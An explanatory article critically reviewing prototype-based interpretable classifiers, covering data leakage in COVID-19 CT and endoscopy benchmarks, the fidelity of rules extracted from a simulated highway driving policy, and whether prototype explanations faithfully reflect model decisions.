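In 2020, Soares, Angelov and colleagues released a larger collection in *SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset*, with 2,482 images from 120 patients, taken directly from hospitals in São Paulo. Sixty patients had COVID-19 and the other sixty had other lung diseases, which makes the task more realistic than telling infected lungs from healthy ones.

The team trained on 80 per cent of the images and tested on the rest. xDNN reached an accuracy of 97.38 per cent. VGG-16, the network that supplies xDNN's features, and ResNet, a newer network, each reached 94.96 per cent when used as classifiers themselves. The published table lists xDNN's precision as 9.16 per cent, an obvious misprint, since the other scores imply about 99.2 per cent.

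The percentages again allow a reconstruction of the counts. The table below sets them beside those for COVID-CT.

| Test | Method | Infected images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | xDNN | 9 of 79 | 8 of 70 |
| COVID-CT | Baseline network | 10 of 42 | 1 of 30 |
| São Paulo | xDNN | 11 of 246 | 2 of 250 |
| São Paulo | ResNet | 7 of 246 | 18 of 250 |

Soares and colleagues write that xDNN did better than the other methods on every measure, but ResNet missed fewer infected images than xDNN did. On COVID-CT, by contrast, xDNN missed fewer infections than the neural network but raised more false alarms. The balance between missed infections and false alarms seems to depend on the data and the settings, so it would be a mistake to choose prototype rules on the assumption that they are especially good at catching disease.

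The two results may come from different learning procedures. The São Paulo paper includes an extra condition that also makes an image a prototype if it lies too far from every existing prototype. The journal paper on xDNN lacks this condition.

xDNN's lead over ResNet comes to 12 images out of 496. Each patient supplied about 21 images, of which about four would land in the test, so three patients could account for the whole difference.

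### The same patient in training and test

A more serious problem is that the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets. A random split would put about 17 of a patient's 21 images in the training set and four in the test set. For nearly every test image, the training set would then include other images of the same patient, often the slice just above or below. Soares and colleagues do not say that they kept each patient's images in the same set.

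A random split can put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets. A model that cannot detect COVID-19 but can identify individual patients from their chest images could then label nearly every test image correctly, by matching it to a training image of the same patient and repeating that label. On new patients, its accuracy would fall to chance, about 50 per cent. A high score on a random split therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to recognize the disease.

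Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, tested how the way images are split between training and test sets affects accuracy on the São Paulo scans. Their own black-box network reached 98.99 per cent with the same kind of split as Soares and colleagues used, slightly above xDNN. Its accuracy averaged 98.5 per cent over five rounds with a random split, but 86.6 per cent over five rounds with all of each patient's images in the same set.

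The results also varied much more when no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, with a standard deviation of about 10 points between rounds instead of 0.4. Each test set had only about 24 patients, so a few difficult ones could change the result a lot. For judging performance on new people, the collection's size is closer to 120 patients than to 2,482 images.

Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*, found an even larger drop. They collected about 83,000 slices from 334 people in Isfahan, Iran, and tested nine networks under both kinds of split. The table gives the accuracies of four of these networks alongside Silva and colleagues' result.

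| Data | Model | Random split | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo | Silva and colleagues' network | 98.5% | 86.6% |
| Isfahan | COVID-Net | 99% | 60% |
| Isfahan | Network based on NASNet | 94% | 66% |
| Isfahan | VGG-16 | 84% | 62% |
| Isfahan | M1-COVID, a small network | 99% | 58% |

M1-COVID has only three convolutional layers, yet on the random split it did as well as COVID-Net, a network that other researchers had designed specifically for the disease. This suggests that the random split was easy for reasons unrelated to medicine. Parsarad and colleagues also drew a map in which similar slices lie close together. The slices of ten randomly chosen people formed a separate cluster for each person.

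None of these networks is a prototype classifier, so the tables do not show how far xDNN's 97.38 per cent would fall, but there is little reason to expect a smaller drop. xDNN labels an image by finding the most similar stored example, and for a slice of someone's chest that is likely to be another slice of the same chest. On COVID-CT, xDNN kept roughly one in ten training images as prototypes. At that rate, each São Paulo patient would have supplied nearly two prototypes on average.

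This problem should affect COVID-CT less, because its final version has 349 COVID images from 216 patients, an average of fewer than two per patient. That may be one reason xDNN scored lower there than on the São Paulo scans.

### Scans from elsewhere

Splitting images by patient does not guarantee a realistic test either. Parsarad and colleagues tried several networks on another public collection, already split by patient, and all scored above 86 per cent. But COVID-Net, the network proposed for that collection, did poorly on the Isfahan scans. Parsarad and colleagues conclude that the collection contained unusually clean and easy images.

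Silva and colleagues also trained their network on one collection and tested it on another. After training on the São Paulo scans, it labelled 56.2 per cent of a set of 203 COVID-CT images correctly. Software that answered "non-COVID" every time would have got 51.7 per cent. When the network was trained on COVID-CT and tested on the São Paulo scans, its accuracy was 45.3 per cent, worse than random guessing. When it was trained and tested on COVID-CT, its accuracy reached 87.7 per cent.

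Some of that collapse is due to the unusual composition of COVID-CT, and a network trained on one hospital's scans might do better on another hospital's scans than on figures from journals. But a network that had learned to recognize the signs of COVID-19 in the lungs should still have done better. *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning* concludes that such methods would have to improve significantly before hospitals could consider them, and calls for larger and more diverse datasets.

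The São Paulo collection has since grown to 4,173 images from 210 patients. *A large multiclass dataset of CT scans for COVID-19 identification* describes this larger version, again with xDNN as the baseline method. *COVID-Nets* tests black-box networks on it, with the images ordered by patient, and reports accuracies of up to 93.87 per cent. High scores are therefore still possible on these scans, but the test images come from the same hospitals as the training images, so the results are not external validation.

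### Why a readable rule does not reveal the problem

A doctor reading the rules would have trouble noticing that a test image and the prototype that decided its label come from the same person, because nothing in the pictures indicates it. The software shows the two images side by side, and they look almost identical, down to the shape of the ribs and the shadows in the lungs. The label is correct and the reasoning looks excellent. The explanation is also faithful, since the resemblance did decide the label.

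A closer match makes the explanation more convincing, and slices from the same patient match most closely. A readable rule based on such a match could even make a reviewer more confident in a meaningless test result. Parsarad and colleagues similarly argue that the heat maps often presented with COVID-19 classifiers can indicate what a model responds to in one set of images but are not evidence that it will work on others.

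If the engineers have kept the patient numbers, prototypes offer a simple way to detect whether images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. The engineers can count how often the winning prototype comes from the patient in the test image. In a sound test, this never happens. If it happens most of the time, the accuracy figure can't predict how well the method will work on new patients. A black-box network has no stored cases to check this way, so the prototype method has an advantage for an auditor. However, the check relies on patient records rather than the images themselves, and someone has to think of looking at them.

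The same check could cover other shortcuts. If COVID prototypes are the closest match mainly for images from one scanner, and that scanner was in a COVID ward, the software may have learned to recognize the scanner. An auditor would need to know the scanner, hospital and date for every prototype. Soares and colleagues write that the hospitals left out each patient's detailed characteristics for ethical reasons, which limits what outsiders can find out.

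### Endoscopy images

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) provide a much cleaner comparison between prototype rules and black-box classifiers. All the methods in their study used the same features from the same unchanged network, so any difference in results comes from the last step, where only some of the methods use prototypes.

The performance measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every possible setting. It equals the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen abnormal image above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC covers all settings, it avoids the problem in the COVID-CT comparison, where each system had a different balance of misses and false alarms.

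On KID, a collection of images from cameras that patients swallow, the prototype rules had an AUC of 0.80 with features from a network trained on endoscopy images. Two black-box classifiers, a support vector machine and a linear probe, had an AUC of 0.83. Given one abnormal and one normal image, the rules would therefore rank them in the wrong order about 20 times in 100, and the black-box classifiers about 17 times. With features from a network trained on everyday photographs, the rules' AUC fell to 0.77 or 0.78, while the black-box classifiers stayed at 0.83 to 0.84.

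These figures combine inflammation, damaged blood vessels and polyps into one abnormal class. With endoscopy features, the rules reached 0.86 for polyps against normal tissue, while the black-box classifiers reached 0.91 to 0.93. This is the largest gap with those features, and a doctor would very much want the software to catch polyps.

On Kvasir-v2, a collection of ordinary endoscopy images, the rules and the black-box classifiers all scored about 0.99 with endoscopy features. The task was too easy with these features to show much difference between the methods. With features from everyday photographs, the rules dropped to 0.93 or 0.94, while the support vector machine stayed at 0.99.

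Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also tested how well each method marked the area of a polyp. In this test, doctors' outlines provided a correct label for every patch. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. With the endoscopy features, the rules scored 0.82 and the black-box classifiers 0.84. The gap was wider with the other features, where the rules scored only 0.64 and the classifiers about 0.72.

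In all three tests, the prototype rules lost more accuracy than the black-box classifiers when the features were less suitable. This is to be expected because a support vector machine or a linear probe can learn to ignore numbers unrelated to disease. The prototype method measures distance over all 384 numbers equally, so irrelevant differences in lighting or colour can increase a patch's distance from the right example. Hospitals that want prototype rules therefore have more reason than those using black-box classifiers to look for a network trained on their own kind of image.

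Increasing the number of prototypes per class from five to fifteen also raised the rules' AUC on KID from 0.778 to 0.847. The second figure is higher than the rules' 0.80 in the main comparison and higher than the black-box results, although the images and features appear to be the same. The two experiments presumably differed in some other way, such as the choice of split, so the 0.847 does not show that the rules are more accurate than the black-box models.

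It is less clear how far the results apply to new patients. The AUC usually varied by only about 0.01 across the ten random splits used for each test. But the splits were by image, so several frames from one patient, or of one polyp, could appear in both the training and test sets, as with the São Paulo scans. All the methods had the same opportunity to benefit from this overlap, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute scores, though one method may benefit more than another.

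Vasilakakis and Iakovidis also used the 35 rules from KID to examine artificial images of polyps, which researchers generate to enlarge small collections. About 10 per cent of patches in real polyps were closest to one particular prototype, but none of the patches in images from one generator, StyleGAN, were. The rules thus revealed a kind of tissue that the generator never produced, which a single score for image quality would not have done. A readable model can be useful in this way even if it isn't the most accurate one available.

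### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Angelov and Soares say that existing classifiers offer either high accuracy or high explainability, and claim that xDNN offers both. Bektaş and Gönen also argue that medicine can have both. Their best examples come from genetics, where they describe a model that predicted tumour size at least as accurately as rival methods, such as random forests, while using far fewer inputs. Those inputs were groups of genes with known functions. An interpretable model can do well with such inputs because they already have a meaning, but a prototype model for medical images has to use numbers that have none.

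The endoscopy study gives the best estimate for images, which is a small loss of accuracy. With suitable features, the rules lost between zero and about seven points of AUC, depending on the task. With unsuitable features, they sometimes lost more. xDNN's apparent gains on COVID-19 scans are weaker evidence, because one comparison used different test images for different methods and the other probably had scans from the same patients in both the training and test sets. These comparisons don't establish whether prototypes improve or reduce accuracy.

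How the models were tested affected accuracy far more than whether they were prototype models or black boxes. When no patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy fell by 12 points for Silva and colleagues' network and by 39 points for COVID-Net. A hospital comparing a prototype classifier at 97 per cent with a black-box network at 95 should therefore ask whether any patients were in both sets before it considers the two-point difference. It should also ask for results from another hospital, which neither the xDNN papers nor the endoscopy study provides.

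Losing three points of accuracy may be acceptable if the rules help doctors catch the software's mistakes. Otherwise, patients face extra errors without any benefit. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis did not test their rules with clinicians, but they name such a test as the natural next step.

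## Driving scenes and rules extracted from a driving policy

Researchers have used prototype rules in driving to recognize road conditions, for example by labelling a camera frame "rainy night", and to imitate a driving policy, which is software that chooses whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or changes lane. The rules have scored about 99 per cent on both tasks, but this does not establish that a car would drive safely.

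### Recognizing road conditions

xDNN labelled 99.59 per cent of the iROADS frames correctly, and VGG-16 labelled 99.51 per cent. With 4,656 frames, this means about 19 errors for xDNN and 23 for VGG-16. Four frames are too few to show that either method is better.

Angelov and Soares used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on a different tenth of the frames in each of ten rounds. They do not mention keeping frames from the same drive together. Auckland University of Technology's *iROADS Dataset* page gives the collection's "sequence length" as 4,656 frames recorded from moving vehicles, and the university elsewhere describes the collection as sequences in seven categories. The images are therefore video frames rather than independent photographs.

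If the split was random, a test frame from the middle of a sequence had a 99 per cent chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set. How much this helped depends on the time between frames. At 25 frames a second, the whole collection would cover about three minutes of driving, and adjacent frames would be nearly identical. At one frame a second, it would cover well over an hour, and adjacent frames would differ more.

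As with the São Paulo scans, software could then score well by recognizing the particular drive. The 347 tunnel frames, for example, might come from only a few tunnels. The k-nearest-neighbours result counts against this explanation. That method labels a new frame by the most similar training frames, so it should have been almost perfect if the training set contained a near-copy of almost every test frame, but it scored only 93.49 per cent. However, Angelov and Soares do not state which features it used or how many neighbours it consulted, so only a test on whole drives that the software has never seen could show whether it relies on recognizing the drive.

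The labels are also only loosely related to driving decisions. They mix lighting, weather and location: daylight, night, rainy day, rainy night, snowy, sun strokes (dazzling sunlight) and tunnel. The software has to pick one, so snow at night becomes either "snowy" or "night". A car could use the label "rainy night" to leave a longer gap or to rely less on its camera, but the label doesn't show where the other cars are, how fast they are moving or whether the next lane is free.

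Lancaster University's *Driverless cars a step closer to our roads* describes the technology as perception and classification that would inform a separate decision-making system. An auditor would therefore also need to see how that system uses the label, such as how much it increases the following distance on a rainy night, and what the car does if the label alternates between "night" and "rainy night" from frame to frame.

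### Imitating a highway policy

In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019) trained a neural network at Ford to drive on a simulated three-lane road with up to 30 other cars. The network learned by trial and error, with rewards for keeping to a desired speed, lane and distance. Once a second it received 27 numbers and chose one of 12 actions. Three numbers described its own car, and the other 24 gave the relative position and speed of the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane.

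A separate hand-written safety check could override the network. Before and during a lane change, it monitored the gaps to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in front and behind in the new lane, and aborted the manoeuvre if any gap became too small. When Nageshrao and colleagues trained the network without this check, it never learned a usable policy and always ended up in a collision.

*Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization* (Soares, Angelov, Nageshrao, Filev and colleagues, 2021) approximates this policy with prototype rules. The team ran the policy in simulation and recorded about 257,000 situations, each with the action the policy chose. They described each situation by 20 inputs, and the recorded actions fell into eight types. The inputs are distances and speeds, so a person can read them directly, unlike the 4,096 numbers that xDNN takes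 from an image.

The team measured fidelity, which is how often the rules chose the same action as the original policy. Their best version used seven of the inputs and reached 98.94 per cent. The recorded action was "maintain" in 84.7 per cent of the situations, so a program that always kept its speed would have matched the policy that often without ever braking. The prototype rules made about 93 per cent fewer errors than such a program would. But the decisions most likely to prevent a crash are among the rare ones, so they barely affect the overall figure.

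The full set of rules has 4,443 prototypes, too many for a person to review. Soares and colleagues therefore merged neighbouring prototypes for the same action into 81 MegaClouds. The table shows how merging affected fidelity.

| Action | Recorded cases | Prototypes | Fidelity | MegaClouds | Fidelity after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 217,494 | 1,315 | 99.8% | 13 | 99.34% |
| Accelerate | 12,706 | 1,009 | 93.3% | 14 | 89.82% |
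| Brake | 6,033 | 482 | 98.5% | 8 | 82.9% |
| Brake hard | 4,530 | 360 | 94.3% | 10 | 81.45% |
| Change lane left | 8,078 | 649 | 90.02% | 15 | 92.76% |
| Change lane left and brake | 213 | 17 | 92.7% | 6 | 72.0% |
| Change lane right | 7,704 | 607 | 95.4% | 11 | 97.31% |
| Change lane right and brake | 102 | 4 | 66.7% | 4 | 72.72% |
| All actions | | 4,443 | 98.94% | 81 | 97.88% |

Overall fidelity fell by only about one point, but that doubled the number of disagreements with the policy. Fidelity fell much more for braking. Disagreements rose from about 6 in 100 to 19 in 100 on hard braking, and from fewer than 2 in 100 to 17 in 100 on ordinary braking. Overall fidelity stayed high because "maintain" makes up most of the data and its score hardly changed.

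Merging changes decisions here because the software scores a MegaCloud by raising the situation's similarity to each prototype to the sixth power, averaging the results and taking the sixth root. A hard-braking MegaCloud contains 36 prototypes on average. If a situation matches one of them exactly and is unlike all the others, the MegaCloud scores about 0.55 instead of 1, and another action may score higher. The rarest action has as many MegaClouds as prototypes, so merging doesn't lower its score, which may be why its fidelity rose.

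That rise could also be due to chance. A fifth of the 102 cases is about 20, and if 66.7 per cent means 14 out of 21, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45 to 83 per cent.

It is also unclear what the scores for single actions measure. The natural reading of 94.3 per cent, that the rules braked hard in that share of the situations where the policy did, does not fit the scores that Soares and colleagues report for a support vector machine, one of the standard classifiers they used for comparison. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores would give an overall fidelity of 83.2 per cent, but the study reports 87.08. The figures may instead show how often the policy also braked hard when a method chose hard braking. They would then leave out every situation where the policy braked hard and the rules did not, the error an auditor would worry about most. The study includes a confusion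 matrix, which compares the two sets of actions case by case, for its best version but not for the MegaClouds.

Other methods did as well or better on some of the dangerous actions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a lower overall fidelity of 98.31 per cent but scored 98.1 per cent on hard braking. A single decision tree scored 82.26 per cent on hard braking, slightly above the MegaClouds, and 82.92 per cent on changing lane left while braking, well above their 72.0 per cent. A small decision tree is also readable, so the study would need to report the size of its tree for readers to judge whether prototypes offer the better compromise.

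### How the study chose its inputs

Soares and colleagues ranked the inputs by a density score and removed the lowest-ranked ones until accuracy began to fall. Fidelity was 94.54 per cent with all 20 inputs, 97.41 with ten, 98.94 with seven, 96.75 with five and 94.89 with three. They describe an 80/20 split into training and validation data, as well as ten-fold cross-validation, but no separate test set. They therefore seem to have used the same scores to choose the number of inputs and to report the final result.

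This probably inflated the overall figure very little, because there were only five options, the validation set had about 51,000 cases, and seven inputs scored 1.5 points above the next best option. It is more of a concern for the rare actions. As the number of inputs fell from 20 to three, fidelity on the rarest action went from 50 per cent to 38, 67, 76 and then 67, which looks largely like noise. The competing methods also had to use the seven inputs that worked best for the prototype rules, and might have done better with others.

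The results may also be inflated because the policy made a decision every second, and situations one second apart are often similar. If the split was random, many validation cases would have had close neighbours in the training data, as with the video frames in iROADS. Soares and colleagues do not say that they kept each simulated drive on one side of the split.

A more basic weakness is that the ranking does not measure whether an input affects the action. It comes from *Explainable Density-based Approach for Self-driving Actions Classification* (2019), by the same team, and gives an input a high score if most of its values lie close to their average, relative to their spread. An input with the same value in 99 cases out of 100 scores about 0.98, while one split evenly between two values scores 0.5. If the position of a nearby car varied a great deal, the ranking could discard it even if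 the policy relied on it for every lane change.

### An audit of the lane-change rule

The study prints a rule for "change lane left and brake". It has seven conditions, joined by AND, on the following inputs:

- the relative speed of the car and the vehicle in the centre lane
- the position of the vehicle ahead on the left
- the speed of the vehicle ahead on the left
- the position of the vehicle ahead in the centre
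- the position of the vehicle ahead on the right
- the speed of the vehicle ahead on the right
- the position of the vehicle behind in the centre.

Each condition is fully met within a range of values and met less the further a value falls outside it. None of the conditions involves the vehicle behind on the left, which a driver would check for before moving into the left lane.

Suppose the car is in the centre lane and another vehicle is 40 metres behind it on the left. If both travel at the same speed, there is room to change lane. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second faster, it will close the gap in four seconds, before the five-second lane change is complete. The printed rule holds to the same degree in both situations because all seven of its inputs are the same. Ford's safety check would allow the lane change in the first situation and block it in the second. It subtracts the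 distance that the other vehicle would gain in three seconds and requires more than 15 metres to remain. The subtraction leaves 40 metres at equal speeds and 10 metres with the faster vehicle.

A reader can therefore be certain that this rule ignores a fast vehicle behind on the left. The 92.7 per cent fidelity for this action does not reveal this. It was measured on situations that arose while the original policy was driving, and if a fast vehicle was rarely close behind on the left in those situations, ignoring it would barely lower the fidelity. Someone reading the seven conditions can find the omission in a minute, which would be very hard with 4,443 prototypes or the weights of a neural network.

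The reader can find other problems in the same way. The rule omits the car's own position across the road, so its conditions may not establish whether there is a lane to the left. It includes two conditions on the vehicle ahead on the right, which seems less relevant to a move to the left. Soares and colleagues write that the method selects separate inputs for each action, but this rule uses the same seven that they list for "maintain".

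But the original policy may well have used information about the vehicle behind on the left, even though the rule does not. The network received four numbers about that vehicle. Three of them were among the 20 inputs that Soares and colleagues started with, but their ranking removed all three.

Alternatively, the policy may really have learned to ignore that vehicle. In Ford's simulation, the other cars always respond to the car ahead in their lane, so a car that has just been cut off slows down. The safety check also blocked the most dangerous lane changes during training. With both protections in place, the network had less need to learn to account for traffic behind it. On a real road, where some drivers react late, ignoring that vehicle could cause a crash if the safety check failed.

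Engineers can find out by testing the network directly. They could keep the other inputs fixed, move the vehicle behind on the left closer and make it faster, and record whether the chosen action changes. If it never does, the policy ignores that vehicle, as the rule does. If it does, the rule is a misleading explanation of the policy. They should run the test with the safety check off and again with it on, because the check could hide this flaw in the network. The study does not specify whether the actions were recorded before or after the safety check, so the rules may reflect a mixture of the network's choices and the check's corrections.

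An auditor should also check whether the printed rule produced the published scores. The scores for the MegaClouds appear to come from the formula based on similarity to prototypes. The printed rule replaces that formula with a separate range for each input, and Soares and colleagues do not report how closely this simplified version matches the formula's outputs.

### Why fidelity does not establish safe driving

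The study measured fidelity on situations that the original policy had driven into. If the rules controlled the car, their decisions would determine the next situation. For example, when a lorry ahead slows down, the policy might brake while the rules keep the car's speed constant for another second. The gap would then be shorter than the policy would have allowed, and perhaps shorter than in any recorded case. The nearest prototype may be a poor match for this new situation, which makes another mistake more likely. With each mistake, the car could move further from the situations used to test the rules.

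Even without this effect, at one decision per second and a fidelity of 98.94 per cent, the rules would disagree with the policy about twice in 200 seconds. If the disagreements were independent, only about 12 per cent of 200-second drives would have none, or about 1 per cent with the MegaClouds. Many disagreements would be harmless, such as accelerating a second late on an empty road, but missing a single hard brake might cause harm.

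In a closed-loop test, the software controls the vehicle and has to deal with the consequences, while an open-loop test is a comparison on recorded situations. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020), whose team also included Nageshrao and Filev, used both kinds of test. It extracted decision trees with short formulas instead of prototypes. Some of the trees learned from situations in their natural proportions and others from balanced data, with about the same number of situations for every action. The table shows how often the trees agreed with the original network and how often they completed the task when in control.

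| Simulated task | Training data | Agreement with the network | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | | 96.5% | 100% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | Natural | 91.2% | 99% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | Balanced | 87.2% | 100% |
| Landing a spacecraft | Natural | 81.7% | 48% |
| Landing a spacecraft | Balanced | 71.5% | 93% |

On the landing task, the trees that agreed less with the network landed almost twice as often as those that agreed more. They landed nearly as often as the network itself, which completed 94 per cent of its attempts. Balanced data gave more weight to rare actions, some of which probably matter most for landing. Dhebar and colleagues conclude that certain decisions have little effect on the outcome, so mistakes in them do no harm. Overall agreement counts those decisions as heavily as the critical ones. The highway study's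 data have the same problem, because 85 per cent of them are labelled "maintain".

One of the smaller trees brought the spacecraft close to the landing pad, but in most attempts it then hovered there until time ran out. After Dhebar and colleagues adjusted the numbers in its rules to improve the result in closed-loop simulation, it landed successfully. The same kind of adjustment raised the completion rate of another small tree, with four rules, from 51 to 96 per cent. In the car-following task, the adjusted rules kept to the target distance of 30 metres more closely than the original network did.

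After such an adjustment, however, the rules are a new controller and may no longer explain the old one. Rules meant to explain a network that stays in the car need high fidelity to it, especially in critical situations. If the rules are meant to replace the network, fidelity hardly matters, but engineers have to show that the rules drive safely. Soares and colleagues present their rules as an explainable alternative to the network but report no test in which the rules control the car.

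### Prototypes in control

*ProtoX*, the post-hoc explainer from 2022, was also open-loop. Its stated goal is to match the original agent, regardless of how well the imitation would perform. On Pong, Seaquest and two levels of Super Mario, it did so in 93 to 96 per cent of situations, using 12 to 42 prototypes per game. The paper describes it as the first method to explain such an agent through prototypes, although the highway study had appeared a year earlier.

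Unlike the highway study, *ProtoX* measures fidelity separately at "flip points", the moments when the agent changes its action. Fidelity there fell to 84 per cent in Pong, 87 in Seaquest and 89 in the harder Mario level, but stayed at 94 in the easier one. In driving, a flip point would be the moment the car starts to brake. This measure is useful for any driving policy because a program that always repeated the last action could score well on most of a motorway drive but would miss every flip point.

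The games also show a limitation of using pictures as explanations. In Seaquest, the agent had learned to shoot at enemies before they entered the screen, so in some of the prototypes it appears to be shooting at nothing. A prototype of a car braking for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van might be just as puzzling.

In 2026, Vamshi and Yang tested prototypes in closed loop in CarRacing, a simple racing game. With automatically selected prototypes, their network earned an average reward of 220.9, compared with 219.6 for the original black-box network. The reward fell to −10.2 when the network learned its prototypes together with the driving task, and to −1.6 when the prototypes were cluster centres found by k-means. A prototype-based network can therefore control a simulated car as well as a black-box network, but its performance depends heavily on how the prototypes are chosen.

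The game rewards a car for getting round a track quickly and has no traffic, so the result does not show how prototypes would handle a lane change. The average reward also does not show how the car behaves at its worst. Much of the successful network's performance probably comes from the encoder it kept from the original network, which had already learned to drive.

The widely used simulator nuPlan offers more realistic closed-loop tests, each starting from a recording of real traffic. According to *Closing the Loop* (2025), nuPlan draws on more than 1,300 hours of driving, and the other road users can repeat their recorded movements or react through a simple driver model. Its open-loop scores measure how closely a planned path resembles an expert's, while its closed-loop scores cover severe failures, efficiency and comfort, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025).

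Replayed traffic can't react to the car being tested. If the car cuts in front of a recorded vehicle, that vehicle continues as recorded, even if its driver would have braked. Reactive traffic avoids this problem, but the results depend on how realistically the other vehicles react. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the simple driver model with more realistic traffic. Planners based on hand-written rules scored lower there than in the original simulator, and *nuPlan-R* suggests that they had benefited from the other vehicles' simplified behaviour. The highway rules could benefit similarly if engineers tested them only in Ford's simulation. A test of the lane-change rule should therefore include fast vehicles behind on the left, some of which brake late or not at all.

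## Whether the prototype shown explains the decision

The lane-change rule may misrepresent Ford's driving network, because Soares and colleagues extracted the rule from a network that does not use it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin bases her case against black-box models on this kind of risk. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model in every case, because it would then be an equivalent model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a judge or doctor can't tell which cases those are.

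An explanation that predicts a model's output correctly may still give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin objects that the simple model may depend on race even if COMPAS does not, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. She also criticizes heat maps, which show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In her example, the heat maps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

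Rudin also doubts that black boxes are usually more accurate, especially on data with meaningful inputs. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. For images, her main example of such a model is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop.

The main objection to this remedy is that the numbers a prototype network compares still come from a black box. A doctor who sees two scans side by side learns that the software rated them as similar, but not in what way.

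A picture of a prototype also doesn't prove that the model compares cases at all. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) produces such pictures for an ordinary classifier without changing its predictions. It uses an image generator to create synthetic examples that strongly activate one direction in the classifier's feature space, and shows them to the reader as prototypes. The classifier doesn't use these images to make its predictions. An auditor therefore has to check where a prototype came from before treating it as a reason for the decision.

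### Explanations or validation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubt that current explanation methods protect individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they point out that a heat map over part of a lung doesn't show what about that area mattered. Readers tend to assume that the software relied on what a doctor would look for. Ghassemi and colleagues consider thorough validation on varied groups of patients a more direct safeguard. Doctors already prescribe some medicines because trials show that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

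This criticism applies to prototype rules as well as post-hoc methods. A prototype rule uses its explanation to decide, which answers the charge that the explanation is unfaithful. But a reader shown two similar scans still has to work out why they led to the decision, as much as a reader shown a coloured area on a lung.

A stronger reply is that validation can also go wrong, as it did with the random splits of the São Paulo scans. Prototypes with patient numbers attached would have helped to find that fault. An explanation cannot supply an error rate, but it may show why a single diagnosis was missed, which an error rate cannot do. Its value depends on whether the picture shows the real reason for the decision, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

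### Similar to the network but not to a person

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) turned the objection into a testable condition. They argue that a person can understand ProtoPNet's comparisons only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition with photographs of 200 bird species.

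In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with photographs in which the network sensibly matched a bird's head to a stored picture of a head. They then altered some of the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score. They repeated this on 200 photographs and tried to move each of the five best matches. At least one match moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one network and in 93 per cent with another. An accuracy test would not have detected this, because the labels stayed correct.

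No camera would produce these changes by accident, but the other experiment used JPEG compression, which is common. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if two institutions had supplied the images. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training photographs, and on the original test photographs.

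| Feature network | Same compression as in training | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The entire loss came from the 100 species whose training photographs were compressed, because the photographs of the other species were identical in both tests. Accuracy on those 100 species fell by 63 to 72 points, assuming each species had about the same number of test photographs. The networks had apparently learned to tell the two groups of species apart by the traces of compression. They did slightly better on the compressed test than networks trained on uncompressed photographs, which scored 76 to 80 per cent.

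The explanations showed heads and wings but did not reveal that the network was relying on image compression, which a person can barely see. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarity scores dropped and other prototypes ranked highest, so the network gave different reasons for what looked like the same picture. They warn that such a fault is easy to spot in pictures of birds but harder to spot in medical images. It could arise in the COVID-CT images, which came from many journals and preprints.

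Compression was easy to deal with. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of all training images, accuracy was between 75 and 78 per cent on both tests, and the scores became much steadier. Special training against the deliberate changes reduced their success rate from 99.5 to 34 per cent for one network and from 93 to 27 per cent for the other, but accuracy fell by about 20 points in both. Engineers can therefore protect a model against ordinary disturbances that they know about, but it is difficult to think of them all.

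This only partly applies to whole-image rules such as xDNN. A match can't move from head to stomach in xDNN, because it compares whole images. However, its scores depend on a network of the same kind, so an invisible change could still make a different prototype win. Compression might have a weaker effect, since xDNN leaves VGG-16 unchanged and its training can't make the network more sensitive to compression traces, or a stronger one, since xDNN counts all 4,096 numbers equally. An auditor can test this by saving each test image at several levels of compression and recording how often the winning prototype changes.

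### Highlights in the wrong place

ProtoPNet's original method marks the matching part of an image with a box or a heat map by enlarging its grid of similarity scores to the size of the image. Each score depends partly on pixels far outside its own cell, because every layer of the network combines neighbouring cells, but the enlarged grid attributes the score only to the pixels beneath that cell. The box may therefore surround a beak even if something outside the box raised the score.

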